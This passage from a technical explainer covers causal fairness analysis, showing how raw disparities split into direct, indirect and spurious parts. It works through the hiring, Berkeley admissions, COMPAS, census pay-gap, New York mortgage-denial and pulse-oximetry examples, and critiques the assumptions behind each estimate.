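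An auditor can leave the arrows within each group of variables undecided. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that these arrows don't change the average effects in the population, within one sex, or among people with the same confounders. The auditor therefore doesn't have to settle how education, occupation and income affect one another, as someone using causal Shapley values would. The drawback is that the method gives only one indirect effect for all the mediators combined.

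Deciding whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator still takes judgement. The paper lists postcodes among its examples of confounders, which is reasonable if race and location are related only through shared historical causes. But if race affects where people are able to live, the postcode is a mediator, and the disparity that passes through it is indirect rather than spurious.

One of the paper's main examples is COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Race is the protected attribute, age and gender are the confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. Race doesn't cause a person's age or gender, but both are associated with race in these data. The software was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-White defendants as high risk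 than White defendants. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the difference comes from their age and gender, their criminal records or their race.

### Deriving the three parts

Earlier work on mediation split only the total effect, so it had no place for a disparity that the attribute doesn't cause. Zhang and Bareinboim split the raw disparity itself, in what they call the causal explanation formula. Let Y(a, M_b) be the outcome a person would have if A were set to a and the mediators took the values they would have under A = b. The condition after the vertical bar states whose outcomes we are averaging. The three parts are

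direct = E[Y(1, M₀) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, M₀) | A = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, M₁) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, M₀) | A = 0]

spurious = E[Y(1, M₁) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, M₁) | A = 0]

When we add these lines, the middle terms cancel, leaving the raw disparity, which is the average outcome of the actual women minus that of the actual men.

In the example with the city, the men average 80. Switching their sex but keeping their experience gives 78, so the direct part is −2. Also letting their experience change with their sex gives 69, so the indirect part is −9. The actual women average 66, so the spurious part is −3. This last difference can't be an effect of A, because A equals 1 for both the men imagined as women and the actual women.

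The spurious part is also easy to find from records if the standard fairness model holds. Taking men as the baseline, it is

Σ_z E[Y | A = 0, Z = z] × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

Men from the city average 86 points and other men average 71. With 60% from the city, the men's overall average is 80. If only 40% came from the city, as among the women, it would be 77, which gives the same −3.

Zhang and Bareinboim's formula has minus signs because it subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, as Pearl's did for the total effect. When A and M interact, the split again depends on which changes first, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* recommends averaging the two orders. For the formula 50 + 3M − 0.5AM without a confounder, the averages are −4 for the direct part and −11 for the indirect part. These equal the gaps in the marginal Shapley values for sex and experience.

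A disparity can be entirely spurious. In an example from Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires all highly educated applicants and nobody else, and education makes people less religious. A rejected applicant sues for religious discrimination, and the company's data show that it hires non-believers and rejects believers. But an expert witness who tests for direct, indirect and total effects finds almost nothing, because religion has no effect on hiring and the whole disparity comes from education's influence on both.

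"Spurious" here means that A doesn't cause the disparity. The disparity is still real and can be unfair, as when a lender penalises a postcode that merely correlates with religion.

The split can also help an organisation choose a remedy. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated decisions with a raw disparity of 35 percentage points, of which about 7 were direct, 5 indirect and 23 spurious. By their calculation, removing the direct part would leave 28 points, and removing the spurious part would leave 12. This subtraction assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged, which can be false when the routes interact.

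### When the parts cancel

The total effect can miss bias even when measured perfectly. In the hiring example without a confounder, the total effect and the raw disparity are both zero under the formula 50 + 3M + 12A, because its bonus for women offsets their shorter experience.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* calls a measure "admissible" for a route if the measure must be zero whenever the route is absent. A nonzero value therefore proves that the route exists. The natural direct effect is admissible for the direct route, and the natural indirect effect is admissible for the indirect route. The paper proves that the total effect is admissible for neither, so a nonzero total effect doesn't show which route produced it.

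A total effect of zero also doesn't rule out a direct or indirect effect, because the two can cancel. In the paper's example, women at a company perform one unit better than men, and salaries rise by one unit for each unit of performance. An executive's unconscious bias adds one unit to every man's salary. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, but she earns less than a man who performs equally well.

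The spurious part can also offset the direct and indirect parts, so the raw disparity can be small or zero even when they are large. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives the hypothetical example of a firm that hires accountants by a test. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older applicants score higher than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger than the men. Both sexes have the same distribution of test scores and the same hiring rate because the indirect and spurious parts, 14 percentage points each, cancel out. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the raw disparity was below 1 percentage point while the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in size.

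Such cancellations needn't be accidents. Suppose the employer fits a linear model to the managers' old ratings, 50 + 3M − 2A, but requires equal average scores for men and women. The most accurate model that meets this requirement is

f = 43 + 3M + 12A

Both sexes average 73. The model keeps the weight of 3 on experience because that weight predicts best within each sex, and it closes the gap by giving women a 12-point bonus. The requirement has therefore replaced a direct penalty of 2 points with a direct bonus of 12 points, but the indirect effect is still −12.

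*Causal Fairness Analysis* proves a general version of this. If the coefficients of a linear causal model are random, the most accurate linear predictor with no raw disparity will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious parts that are all zero. The paper also tests three existing methods on the COMPAS data. One reweights the training records, one constrains the model during training, and one adjusts its decisions afterwards. All three substantially reduced the raw disparity but did not remove all the parts.

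Whether a 12-point bonus is discrimination or compensation depends on why women have less experience. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest a limit for policies meant to compensate a disadvantaged group. They call a direct advantage "narrowly tailored" if it is no larger than the disparity left by the indirect and spurious parts. The 12-point bonus is exactly at that limit, and a larger one would put men behind.

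Effects can also cancel across people, so any of the three parts can be uninformative. In another hiring example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, while older women are 20 points more likely to be hired than older men. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero. The women are younger on average, so the direct effect among women alone is 3.6 points to their disadvantage. Separating the applicants by age reveals the full 20-point effect in each age group.

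### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, amounts to a total effect of zero for every individual.

This requirement is stricter than a zero average, but effects can still cancel. The company that overpays its men meets it, because each woman's better performance exactly offsets the bias in salaries. The formula 50 + 3M + 12A also meets it, if a woman 2 years above the women's average would have been 2 years above the men's average as a man.

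Nobody can check that last condition. Consider a man with 12 years of experience, 2 above the men's average, whose score is 86. As a woman, he might have had 8 years, 2 above the women's average of 6. His score would then be 50 + 3 × 8 + 12 = 86, and the formula would be fair to him. But whatever raised his experience as a man might have lowered it as a woman, leaving him with 4 years, 2 below the women's average, and a score of 50 + 3 × 4 + 12 = 74. If experience is distributed symmetrically around the average within each sex, both accounts fit the same causal graph and produce the same records. The average total effect is zero in both, but only the first satisfies counterfactual fairness.

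*Causal Fairness Analysis* builds an example like this and proves that, when there are mediators, the effects behind counterfactual fairness generally can't be determined from observational data, even if the analyst knows the whole causal graph. Kusner and colleagues deal with this by requiring a full causal model, including its equations. *Causal Fairness Analysis* argues that this is much harder to meet than drawing a graph, since it could require knowing how decision-makers think. The individual curves in a total dependence plot need the same kind of assumption, because they also estimate what a particular woman's experience would have been as a man.

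A decision rule can also satisfy counterfactual fairness and still produce spurious disparities. The company that hires only educated people satisfies it, since changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision. Kusner and colleagues reply that any such problem lies in the choice of protected attributes. They argue that if race is protected and a mother's race influences her child's, the mother's race should be protected too. *Causal Fairness Analysis* objects that analysts would have to record every ancestor of the attribute, which is rarely possible. In the census and COMPAS data it examines, the protected attributes are associated with other demographic variables, and the data contain no explanation for these associations.

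Counterfactual fairness is still a reasonable aim for someone who thinks no effect of A is acceptable and will let one effect offset another. It is a poor test for direct discrimination, which an auditor can find more easily by switching A in each record.

### Berkeley and justified mediators

Some effects of a protected attribute A may be acceptable. A mediator is justified if people judge its use in a decision legitimate even though A influences the mediator. The standard example is the choice of department in graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973.

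Across the whole graduate school, about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women were admitted. The 14-point gap quoted in *Causal Fairness Analysis* matches the figures for the six largest departments, which have since become a standard teaching dataset:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
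| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But half of the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

We can split the gap by combining one sex's choice of departments with the other's admission rates. If men had kept their choices but faced the women's rates, 51.6% of them would have been admitted, so the direct effect of being a woman is about +7 points. Moving from the men's choices to the women's then lowers the rate to 30.4%, an indirect effect of about −21 points. In the other order, changing the departments first lowers the rate by 14 points, and changing the admission rates then raises it by 0.1 points. The results differ mainly because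 of department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's but few women applied.

The direct effect is therefore either favourable to women or close to zero. This calculation assumes that nothing besides sex influences both the choice of department and admission. For example, if the few women who applied to department A were unusually well qualified, their 82% admission rate would overstate the rate for women in general.

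The same overall gap can arise with or without direct discrimination. *Causal Fairness Analysis* compares two simplified universities. In the first, sciences admit 80% of applicants and arts admit 10%, regardless of sex, and 70% of men but 50% of women apply to sciences. In the second, the choice of department doesn't affect admission, and men's chance of getting in is 14 percentage points higher than women's. Both universities have a raw disparity of 14 points, but only the second discriminates directly.

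People disagree about whether applicants' choice of department excuses the university. *Causal Fairness Analysis* suggests that society may be "guilty" of creating the wrong incentives, while the university may not count as discriminatory because it is responsible for how it treats the applications it receives. In their 1975 Berkeley analysis, Peter Bickel and colleagues found little evidence of bias by the departments, but they concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If those pressures were unfair, the admissions results pass on that unfairness.

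The indirect effect also has two links, and the university has some control over one of them. In the simplified example, women are 20 percentage points less likely to apply to sciences, and applying to sciences raises the chance of admission by 70 points, so the indirect effect is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points. Society may be responsible for the difference in applications, but the difference in admission rates depends partly on how many places each department can offer. The university could narrow the gap by expanding its crowded departments, even if nobody changed their choice of subject. Applicants' choice of department is therefore a good defence for an admissions officer accused of preferring men, but a weaker one for the institution that sets the budgets.

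The case against excusing an indirect effect is stronger if the mediator reflects earlier discrimination, as with the salaries that Grabowicz and colleagues would have a bank correct. The opposing argument is that salary predicts repayment whatever its history, and that the bank did not cause the discrimination. The first argument is about whether the applicant deserved the disadvantage, the second about who should pay to undo it. A decomposition can show how much of the disparity passes through salary, but it can't settle which argument is right.

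Sometimes only part of a mediator's influence is objectionable. A path-specific effect measures A's influence along chosen paths by changing A on those paths and keeping it at the baseline on all others. In the original hiring example, suppose that 3 of women's 4 missing years are due to rejections by past employers and 1 is due to career breaks. Under 50 + 3M − 2A, the path-specific effects are −9 through rejections, −3 through career breaks and −2 along the direct path.

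An auditor who accepts experience as a justified mediator would object to 2 of the 14 points. One who accepts career breaks but not past rejections would object to 11, and one who accepts neither would object to all 14. The applications list only total years of experience, so the auditor would need other evidence to separate the two causes. The standard fairness model can't make this distinction either, because an auditor using it must accept or reject the mediators as a group.

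Accepting a mediator also doesn't require accepting whatever weight the model gives it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proposes a condition called causal predictive parity. Along a justified route, A should have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome, and along any other route it should have no effect on the prediction. Suppose a year of experience adds 2 points to job performance, but the hiring formula gives 3 points for it. Women's 4 fewer years of experience would then justify a gap of 8 points, not the full 12.

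### A pay gap split into its parts

*Causal Fairness Analysis* applies the whole method to US census data from 2018 on government employees. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are marital and family status, education and information about the job. The paper averages the two orders for the direct and indirect parts, and gives 95% confidence intervals:

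| Part of the pay gap | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The parts add up to $13,431, close to the rounded gap of $14,000. The paper's formula subtracts the spurious term, which would give $16,781, so the reported estimate probably already includes the formula's minus sign. If so, differences between the sexes in age, race and nationality slightly reduce men's advantage.

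The paper treats the direct part as evidence that employers pay women less because they are women. The estimate cannot establish this, because it also includes any effects through unrecorded mediators, such as the negotiation of starting salaries. The indirect part, $5,126, combines mediators that people might judge differently. For example, someone could accept a pay difference due to education but reject one due to marital status.

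The paper turns these steps into a procedure, with an R package called faircause. The analyst supplies the data, sorts the variables into the four groups and states whether the confounders or the mediators are justified. The procedure then estimates each part and tests whether the parts without a justification differ from zero. In the census example, the analyst treats the spurious part as justified but not the indirect part.

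### Disparity that a model inherits and disparity that it adds

The census example concerns real salaries. When a model makes the decisions, part of the disparity may already exist in the outcome it predicts, and part may come from how it turns predictions into decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) separate these two parts.

In their main example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It trains a model on these decisions with sex as the only input, and the model correctly gives each woman a 49% chance of being hired and each man a 51% chance. The company then hires everyone whose chance is at least 50%, which means all the men and none of the women. The disparity grows from 2 percentage points to 100, and 98 of those points are due to the cutoff.

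Plecko and Bareinboim measure this with the "margin complement", which is the final decision, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. It is 1 − 0.51 = +0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Since the decision equals the probability plus the margin complement, each part of the disparity in decisions also splits in two:

part of the disparity in decisions = same part in the probabilities + same part in the margin complement

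This holds separately for the direct, indirect and spurious parts. If the standard fairness model is correct and the probabilities are the best possible predictions from A, Z and M, each part of the disparity in the probabilities equals the corresponding part in the real outcome. The disparity in the probabilities then comes from the real outcome, and the margin complement contains the disparity that the cutoff adds.

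A cutoff can increase one part while reducing another. Suppose a PhD also counts, and half of the women and 70% of the men have one. In past decisions, the chance of being hired was 10%, plus 10 points for men and 60 points for a PhD. The direct part of the disparity was 10 points and the indirect part was 0.2 × 60 = 12 points. With a cutoff at 50%, the company hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. The direct part falls to zero and the indirect part rises to 20 points, so the raw disparity only falls from 22 points to 20.

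Even if a mediator is justified, it must therefore still be decided whether the cutoff is allowed to enlarge the disparity that the mediator carries. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish weak justification, which allows only the inherited disparity, from strong justification, which also allows what the cutoff adds.

They apply the method to COMPAS, in a scenario where a court has accepted the indirect and spurious parts as justified. They compare actual reoffending with the score from Northpointe, which developed the software. The spurious parts did not differ significantly, and the indirect part was smaller for the score than for reoffending. Race had a significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending, so by this analysis the model introduced the direct disparity. Applying a 50% cutoff then contributed to all three parts, and a small minority of defendants accounted for most of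 the direct effect.

COMPAS does not ask defendants about their race, so this effect can't come from the software using race as an input. It probably comes from other questionnaire answers that are associated with race but missing from the public data. The comparison also assumes that recorded reoffending matches actual reoffending. If the police were more likely to catch reoffenders of one race, this would introduce a disparity into the records, and the method would count it as inherited from the real world.

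## Estimating the parts from data: mortgage lending and critical care

An auditor who can query a hiring model can find the direct effect of sex without causal assumptions, but the total effect also depends on how sex affects experience, which queries can't show. When people make the decisions, researchers have to estimate both effects from past records, and both estimates depend on assumptions about what the records omit. These assumptions are necessary even with unlimited data because, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* points out, statistical measures alone can't distinguish the causal routes behind a disparity.

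### The assumptions behind each effect

To estimate a direct effect, researchers compare men and women who have the same experience. This comparison can mislead if something unrecorded influences both experience and the decision.

Suppose managers' ratings depend partly on applicants' drive, which managers notice in interviews but nobody records. Men and women have the same drive on average. Each unit of drive (U) adds a year of experience and 1 point to the rating:

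M = 10 − 4A + U + N

rating = 50 + 3M − 2A + U

N stands for everything else that affects experience, and U and N each average zero with a variance of 2. As before, sex has a direct effect of −2 points and an indirect effect of −12. But within each sex, people with more experience tend to have more drive, so ratings rise by 3.5 points per year of experience instead of 3. A researcher without data on drive would attribute 3.5 × 4 = 14 points, the whole gap, to experience and conclude that managers don't penalise women.

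The penalty disappears because women and men with 8 years of experience tend to differ in drive. A woman with 8 years has more experience than the average woman, so she probably has above-average drive, while a man with 8 years has less than the average man and probably has below-average drive. The difference in drive is worth 2 points on average, which exactly offsets the penalty.

*When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) derives the size of this bias for linear models and shows that it can arise even in an experiment that randomises the exposure. The bias can be arbitrarily large even if the missing variable hardly varies. In one simulation with 3,000 records, the analysis was missing a rare confounder, and its intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value only 2% of the time. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

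Researchers also need overlap, meaning both groups must include people with similar values of the confounders and mediators. Where overlap is missing, as for women with 14 years of experience in the hiring data, a regression can only extrapolate from the trend among other people.

Errors in recording the mediator cause a different bias. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a mediator has a reliability of 0.8, often considered acceptable, and a linear analysis understates the indirect effect by about 20%. The same error in the original hiring example would shrink the estimated indirect effect from −12 to −9.6. The total would still be −14, so the estimated direct penalty would grow from 2 points to 4.4.

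The table lists the assumptions each effect requires. The total effect entries follow Miles's *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), and the others follow Schuler and colleagues. The next subsection explains the interventional effects.

| Assumption | Total | Controlled direct | Interventional | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unrecorded influences both A and Y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
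| Nothing unrecorded influences both A and M | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing unrecorded influences both M and Y | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A influences no confounder of M and Y, recorded or not | No | No | No | Yes |
| The groups overlap | On confounders only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assumptions about A are often plausible when A is an attribute people have from birth. The assumption about M and Y, which isn't needed to estimate the total effect, is harder to defend because many things influence both a person's qualifications and how others judge them.

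### Interventional effects

Natural effects need one more assumption because they combine a person's outcome under one value of A with their mediator under the other. Researchers usually assume that, among people with the same confounders, M₀ is independent of the outcome under A = 1 with experience fixed at any given level. Richardson and Rotnitzky criticised this assumption as untestable.

The assumption generally fails if A influences a variable, L, that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, sex might influence whether people work part-time, and part-time work might reduce both their experience and their ratings. To predict a woman's rating with the experience she would have had as a man, we would need to know whether she works part-time as a woman, which affects her rating, and whether she would have worked part-time as a man, which affects the experience, but the data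 contain only one of these facts about each person.

Interventional effects avoid this problem by replacing each person's own M₀ with a random draw. Let G₀ be a draw from the distribution of experience that people with the same confounders would have under A = 0, and let G₁ be the same for A = 1. The interventional direct effect (IDE) and interventional indirect effect (IIE) are

IDE = E[Y(1, G₀)] − E[Y(0, G₀)]

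IIE = E[Y(1, G₁)] − E[Y(1, G₀)]

Because the draw is random, researchers need only the distribution of experience, and not how each person's experience relates to their L. A study of birth outcomes, *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, gives the formula for each average:

E[Y(a, G_b)] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_l Σ_m E[Y | a, l, m, z] × P(l | a, z) × P(m | b, z)

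L takes the values it would have under A = a, while M takes those it would have under A = b. The formula requires data on L and still assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both M and Y. Interventional effects can therefore account for part-time work if the employer recorded it, but not for unrecorded drive.

If no variable like L exists, interventional and natural effects are equal under the usual assumptions. If one does exist, one drawback of interventional effects is that their sum, E[Y(1, G₁)] − E[Y(0, G₀)], can differ from the ordinary total effect, because random draws break the link between each person's mediator and the rest of their circumstances.

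The other drawback is that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if A affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Miles proves this with a population in which A changes the mediator only for people whose outcomes don't depend on it. The random draws give everyone else, whose outcomes do depend on the mediator, values that come partly from the first group, so their outcomes change. With a yes/no outcome, the indirect effect can come close to 25 percentage points.

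Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who think such a complete separation would be extremely unusual. But Miles shows that even ruling it out doesn't guarantee the right sign when everybody's indirect effect has the same direction. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes alternative effects designed to avoid these drawbacks.

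The drawbacks matter most if the aim is to explain how A affects individuals. According to Schuler and colleagues, interventional effects answer "what if" questions about populations, such as how large the gap in ratings would be if women had the men's distribution of experience. An employer planning a training programme might want to know the size of that gap.

### Who is in the data

Even a full set of variables can mislead if the wrong people are in the data. Suppose that borrowers with the same recorded finances can be either stronger or weaker, and that half of each race's borrowers are stronger. Lenders deny 5% of the stronger white borrowers and 25% of the weaker ones, and their denial rates are 5 percentage points higher for Black borrowers of either kind. If everybody applies, lenders deny 15% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the difference equals the direct effect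 of 5 points.

Now suppose half of the weaker Black borrowers don't apply because they expect to be denied. Two thirds of the Black applicants are then strong, and the denial rate for all Black applicants falls to 16.7%. The estimated direct effect is only 1.7 points, although lenders treat each applicant as they did before.

Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here it is the decision to apply, which depends on race and financial strength. Looking only at applicants creates an association between the two that doesn't exist among borrowers in general. Drive caused the same kind of problem in the hiring example, where experience was the collider.

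### Mortgage denials in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* estimates interventional effects from 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. The data come from records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Lenders denied 17.0% of 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of 82,721 white applicants, a raw disparity of 7.5 percentage points.

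The study's causal graph has four mediators between race and denial: income, credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. On average, Black applicants earned $143,600 and white applicants $204,500. Black applicants' loans were 86.7% of the property's value, compared with 79.0% for white applicants. The study treats the income level and minority share of the census tract (a small area used for statistics) as confounders.

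It estimates the effects on a random subsample of 30,000 applications with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with weights that make the groups comparable. Accurate weights can compensate for errors in the outcome model, and vice versa. This protects against some badly fitted models, but not against confounders that are missing from the data.

| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% interval |
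|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | |
| – through income | 1.4 | |
| – through loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 | |
| Total | 7.9 | |
| SHAP attribution to race | 0.8 | |

The study concludes that 77% of the total effect operates through applicants' finances and that 23% is a lower bound on direct discrimination. But the interval for the direct effect is so wide that, if the total effect is 7.9 points, the direct share could be anywhere from about 1% to 46%.

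The figures for the four mediators are also rough. The study multiplies the estimated effect of race on each mediator by the mediator's estimated effect on denial, then scales the results to add up to 6.1. But income is part of the debt-to-income ratio, so a lower income can raise denials through both, and each one's share of the total depends on how the analyst separates them.

### Why SHAP gave a smaller number

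The SHAP figure comes from a gradient-boosted model (one that adds up many small decision trees) trained to predict denials from race, the mediators and the tract data. According to the study, SHAP gives race only 0.8 points because the mediators absorb the indirect effect. This explains why 0.8 is below the total effect of 7.9, but not why it is below the direct effect of 1.9, which also excludes the indirect effect.

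The difference between 0.8 and 1.9 may have no causal meaning, because 0.8 is well inside the interval for the direct effect and the two numbers come from different kinds of model. The small share of Black applicants (7.5%) could also lower the SHAP figure.

### Problems with the mortgage estimates

*Decomposing Discrimination* presents its assumptions as weaker than the standard ones and suited to cases where race influences confounders of the mediators and the decision. Its proof uses assumptions about overlap, and about confounding between race and the other variables. But one step of the proof replaces the outcome applicants would have if their finances were set to m with the average outcome of applicants whose finances actually are m. That step is valid only if nothing unrecorded influences both finances and denial, and none of the stated assumptions guarantees this. The resulting formula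 also has no term for L, so it is the ordinary formula for natural effects.

A past bankruptcy, for example, can lower an applicant's credit score and also lead a lender to reject the application. Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) notes that neither the public HMDA data nor a more detailed confidential version records bankruptcies or how promptly applicants answered requests for more information. Cornerstone is a litigation consultancy with an interest in the question, but the gap in the data is real. Cornerstone also cites an analysis of 9 million applications in which the confidential data explained only 39.8% of the variation in lenders' decisions. That figure is weaker evidence, because unexplained variation biases an estimate only if it is related to race or to the mediators.

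The credit scores raise a more serious problem because they depend partly on the outcome they are supposed to explain. The public data don't include scores, so the study estimated them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for rejected ones. If a lender cites poor credit history when it rejects someone, that reason helps determine the applicant's estimated score, which then seems to predict the rejection. In the extreme case, a score that exactly matched the lender's decision would leave no direct effect, however much lenders discriminated.

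Interest rates can introduce bias too. If lenders charge Black borrowers more than white borrowers with equal credit, the method gives the Black borrowers scores that are too low. The analysis would then count part of the lenders' unequal treatment as an effect of credit. Because these errors are related to the outcome, they could bias the indirect effect in either direction. The study describes them as classical measurement error, which is unrelated to the outcome and would probably make the indirect effect look too small.

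*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) used better data: actual credit scores from the confidential HMDA data for 2018 to 2020. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) also used confidential data on applications and found that recorded risk factors explained most of the disparity between minority and white applicants, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Using recommendations from automated underwriting systems that don't consider race, it then found that risk factors missing from its data explained at least part of this remainder.

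The New York estimate of 1.9 points is near the top of that range. The samples differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the finding by Bhutta and colleagues makes it doubtful that all 1.9 points are due to discrimination.

The study's argument that 1.9 points is a lower bound also has a mathematical error. It assumes that denials never become less likely as the mediators get worse, then applies Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with the function of an average. One step is valid only if the probability of denial rises at an increasing rate as finances worsen, and the next is valid only if it rises at a decreasing rate. Both conditions can hold only if the relationship is a straight line, and the study's assumption doesn't imply either one.

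The sample includes only loans that lenders made and applications they denied. It leaves out people who withdrew, never completed an application or never applied, so it could have the selection problem described above. The study acknowledges that census tracts might be mediators, since race can affect where people live. Treating them as mediators would make the direct effect smaller and the indirect effect larger.

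All these problems concern the first version of the study, dated 31 March 2026. They don't show that lenders treat Black and white applicants equally. The true direct effect could be larger than 1.9 points if the estimated credit scores absorb some discrimination, or smaller if unrecorded risks account for some of the gap.

### Oxygen readings and ventilation

A study of intensive care separates one mediator from many others. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen saturation of a patient's blood, usually from light shone through a finger. They tend to overestimate saturation in people with dark skin, so a patient can have dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether such racial differences in readings affect who receives invasive ventilation and for how long.

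Their causal graph is the standard fairness model with the mediators divided into two groups, M and L. M contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate measurement of oxygen saturation from an arterial blood sample, and the difference between the two. L contains other measurements taken after admission, such as laboratory results, temperature and breathing rate. The confounders, Z, are age, gender and two scores for the patient's health before intensive care.

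L can influence both M and the decision to ventilate, and race can influence L. The data therefore can't determine the natural indirect effect through M alone. They can determine a path-specific effect, if the graph is correct. It compares the outcomes of Black patients with the outcomes they would have if their oxygen measurements were those of white patients with the same L and Z. For the second set of outcomes, the researchers calculate

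Σ_z P(z) Σ_l P(l | A = 1, z) Σ_m P(m | A = 0, l, z) × E[Y | A = 1, l, m, z]

Race is set to white (A = 0) only in the term for the oxygen measurements. Zhang and colleagues estimated the average with a doubly robust method and rescaled its weights so that a few patients with extreme weights wouldn't dominate the result. In tests on simulated data, this made the estimates vary less.

They used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database covering hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston. Negative values mean that the path through oxygen measurements leads to less ventilation for Black patients:

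| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration (hours) | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measurements have little effect on whether patients are put on a ventilator but a larger effect on how long they stay on it. One explanation they suggest is that doctors consider much more than oxygen saturation when deciding whether to start ventilation. They also repeated the analysis without L, as some earlier work had done. Leaving out L could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

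The intervals look far too narrow. MIMIC-IV includes only about 400 Black patients, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points in their ventilation rate corresponds to less than half a patient. When the researchers tested the estimator on partly simulated eICU data, with samples of 32,000, its standard error was 0.7 points, compared with a margin of 0.02 points on the real data.

The reported intervals might describe the precision of the average over the study's 500 resamples rather than how much the estimate varies from one resample to the next. If so, they should be about 22 (the square root of 500) times as wide, and all four intervals would include zero. The eICU result would still suggest that any effect on ventilation rates is below 1 percentage point, but the evidence for longer ventilation would be weak.

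M includes the true saturation, so if Black patients' oxygen levels really differ from those of white patients with the same L and Z, the estimated effect includes the consequences of that difference as well as those of faulty readings. The data also can't determine the effect if L and M share an unrecorded cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious in intensive care because an undiagnosed lung problem could change both a patient's breathing rate and their oxygen saturation.

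The study may miss some of the harm because it includes only patients who had an arterial blood sample within five minutes of an oximeter reading. Doctors may be less likely to order a sample when the oximeter shows a normal value, so patients with falsely reassuring readings could be missing. For the included patients, doctors also had the accurate measurement and could correct for the oximeter's error, so the results may understate the effect on patients whose doctors had only the oximeter.

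### What sensitivity analysis can rescue

Researchers can't test for confounders they haven't recorded, but they can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. In the example with drive, the estimated direct effect was zero. Suppose a researcher suspects that drive exists and accounts for half the variation in experience within each sex, but doesn't know how much it affects ratings. If each unit of drive adds c points to a rating, the true direct effect is −2c. The data fit every value of c equally well, so the researcher has to judge which values are plausible.

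A common summary is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both variables it confounds to reduce the effect to zero. It is the smallest risk ratio that would be enough if both associations were equally strong.

In the mortgage study, a direct effect of 1.9 points raises the denial rate from 9.5% to 11.4%, a risk ratio of about 1.2. *Decomposing Discrimination* reports an E-value of 1.68, below its benchmark of 2 for a robust result. For the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the formula gives an E-value of about 1.1. A very weak confounder could therefore make the direct effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

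The study interprets its E-value as the strength of a confounder's associations with race and denial, but the doubtful assumption is about confounding between applicants' finances and denial. A German study of education and health, *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, interprets the E-values for its indirect effects as associations with the mediators and the outcome. For women, it reports E-values of 1.92 for the estimate and 1.67 for the end of the interval nearer to no effect, and describes these as relatively high. An Australian trial, *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, more cautiously describes findings with E-values between 1.29 and about 1.97 as potentially at risk from confounding. No fixed cutoff separates safe results from fragile ones, because how large an E-value needs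 to be depends on which confounders are likely in each case.

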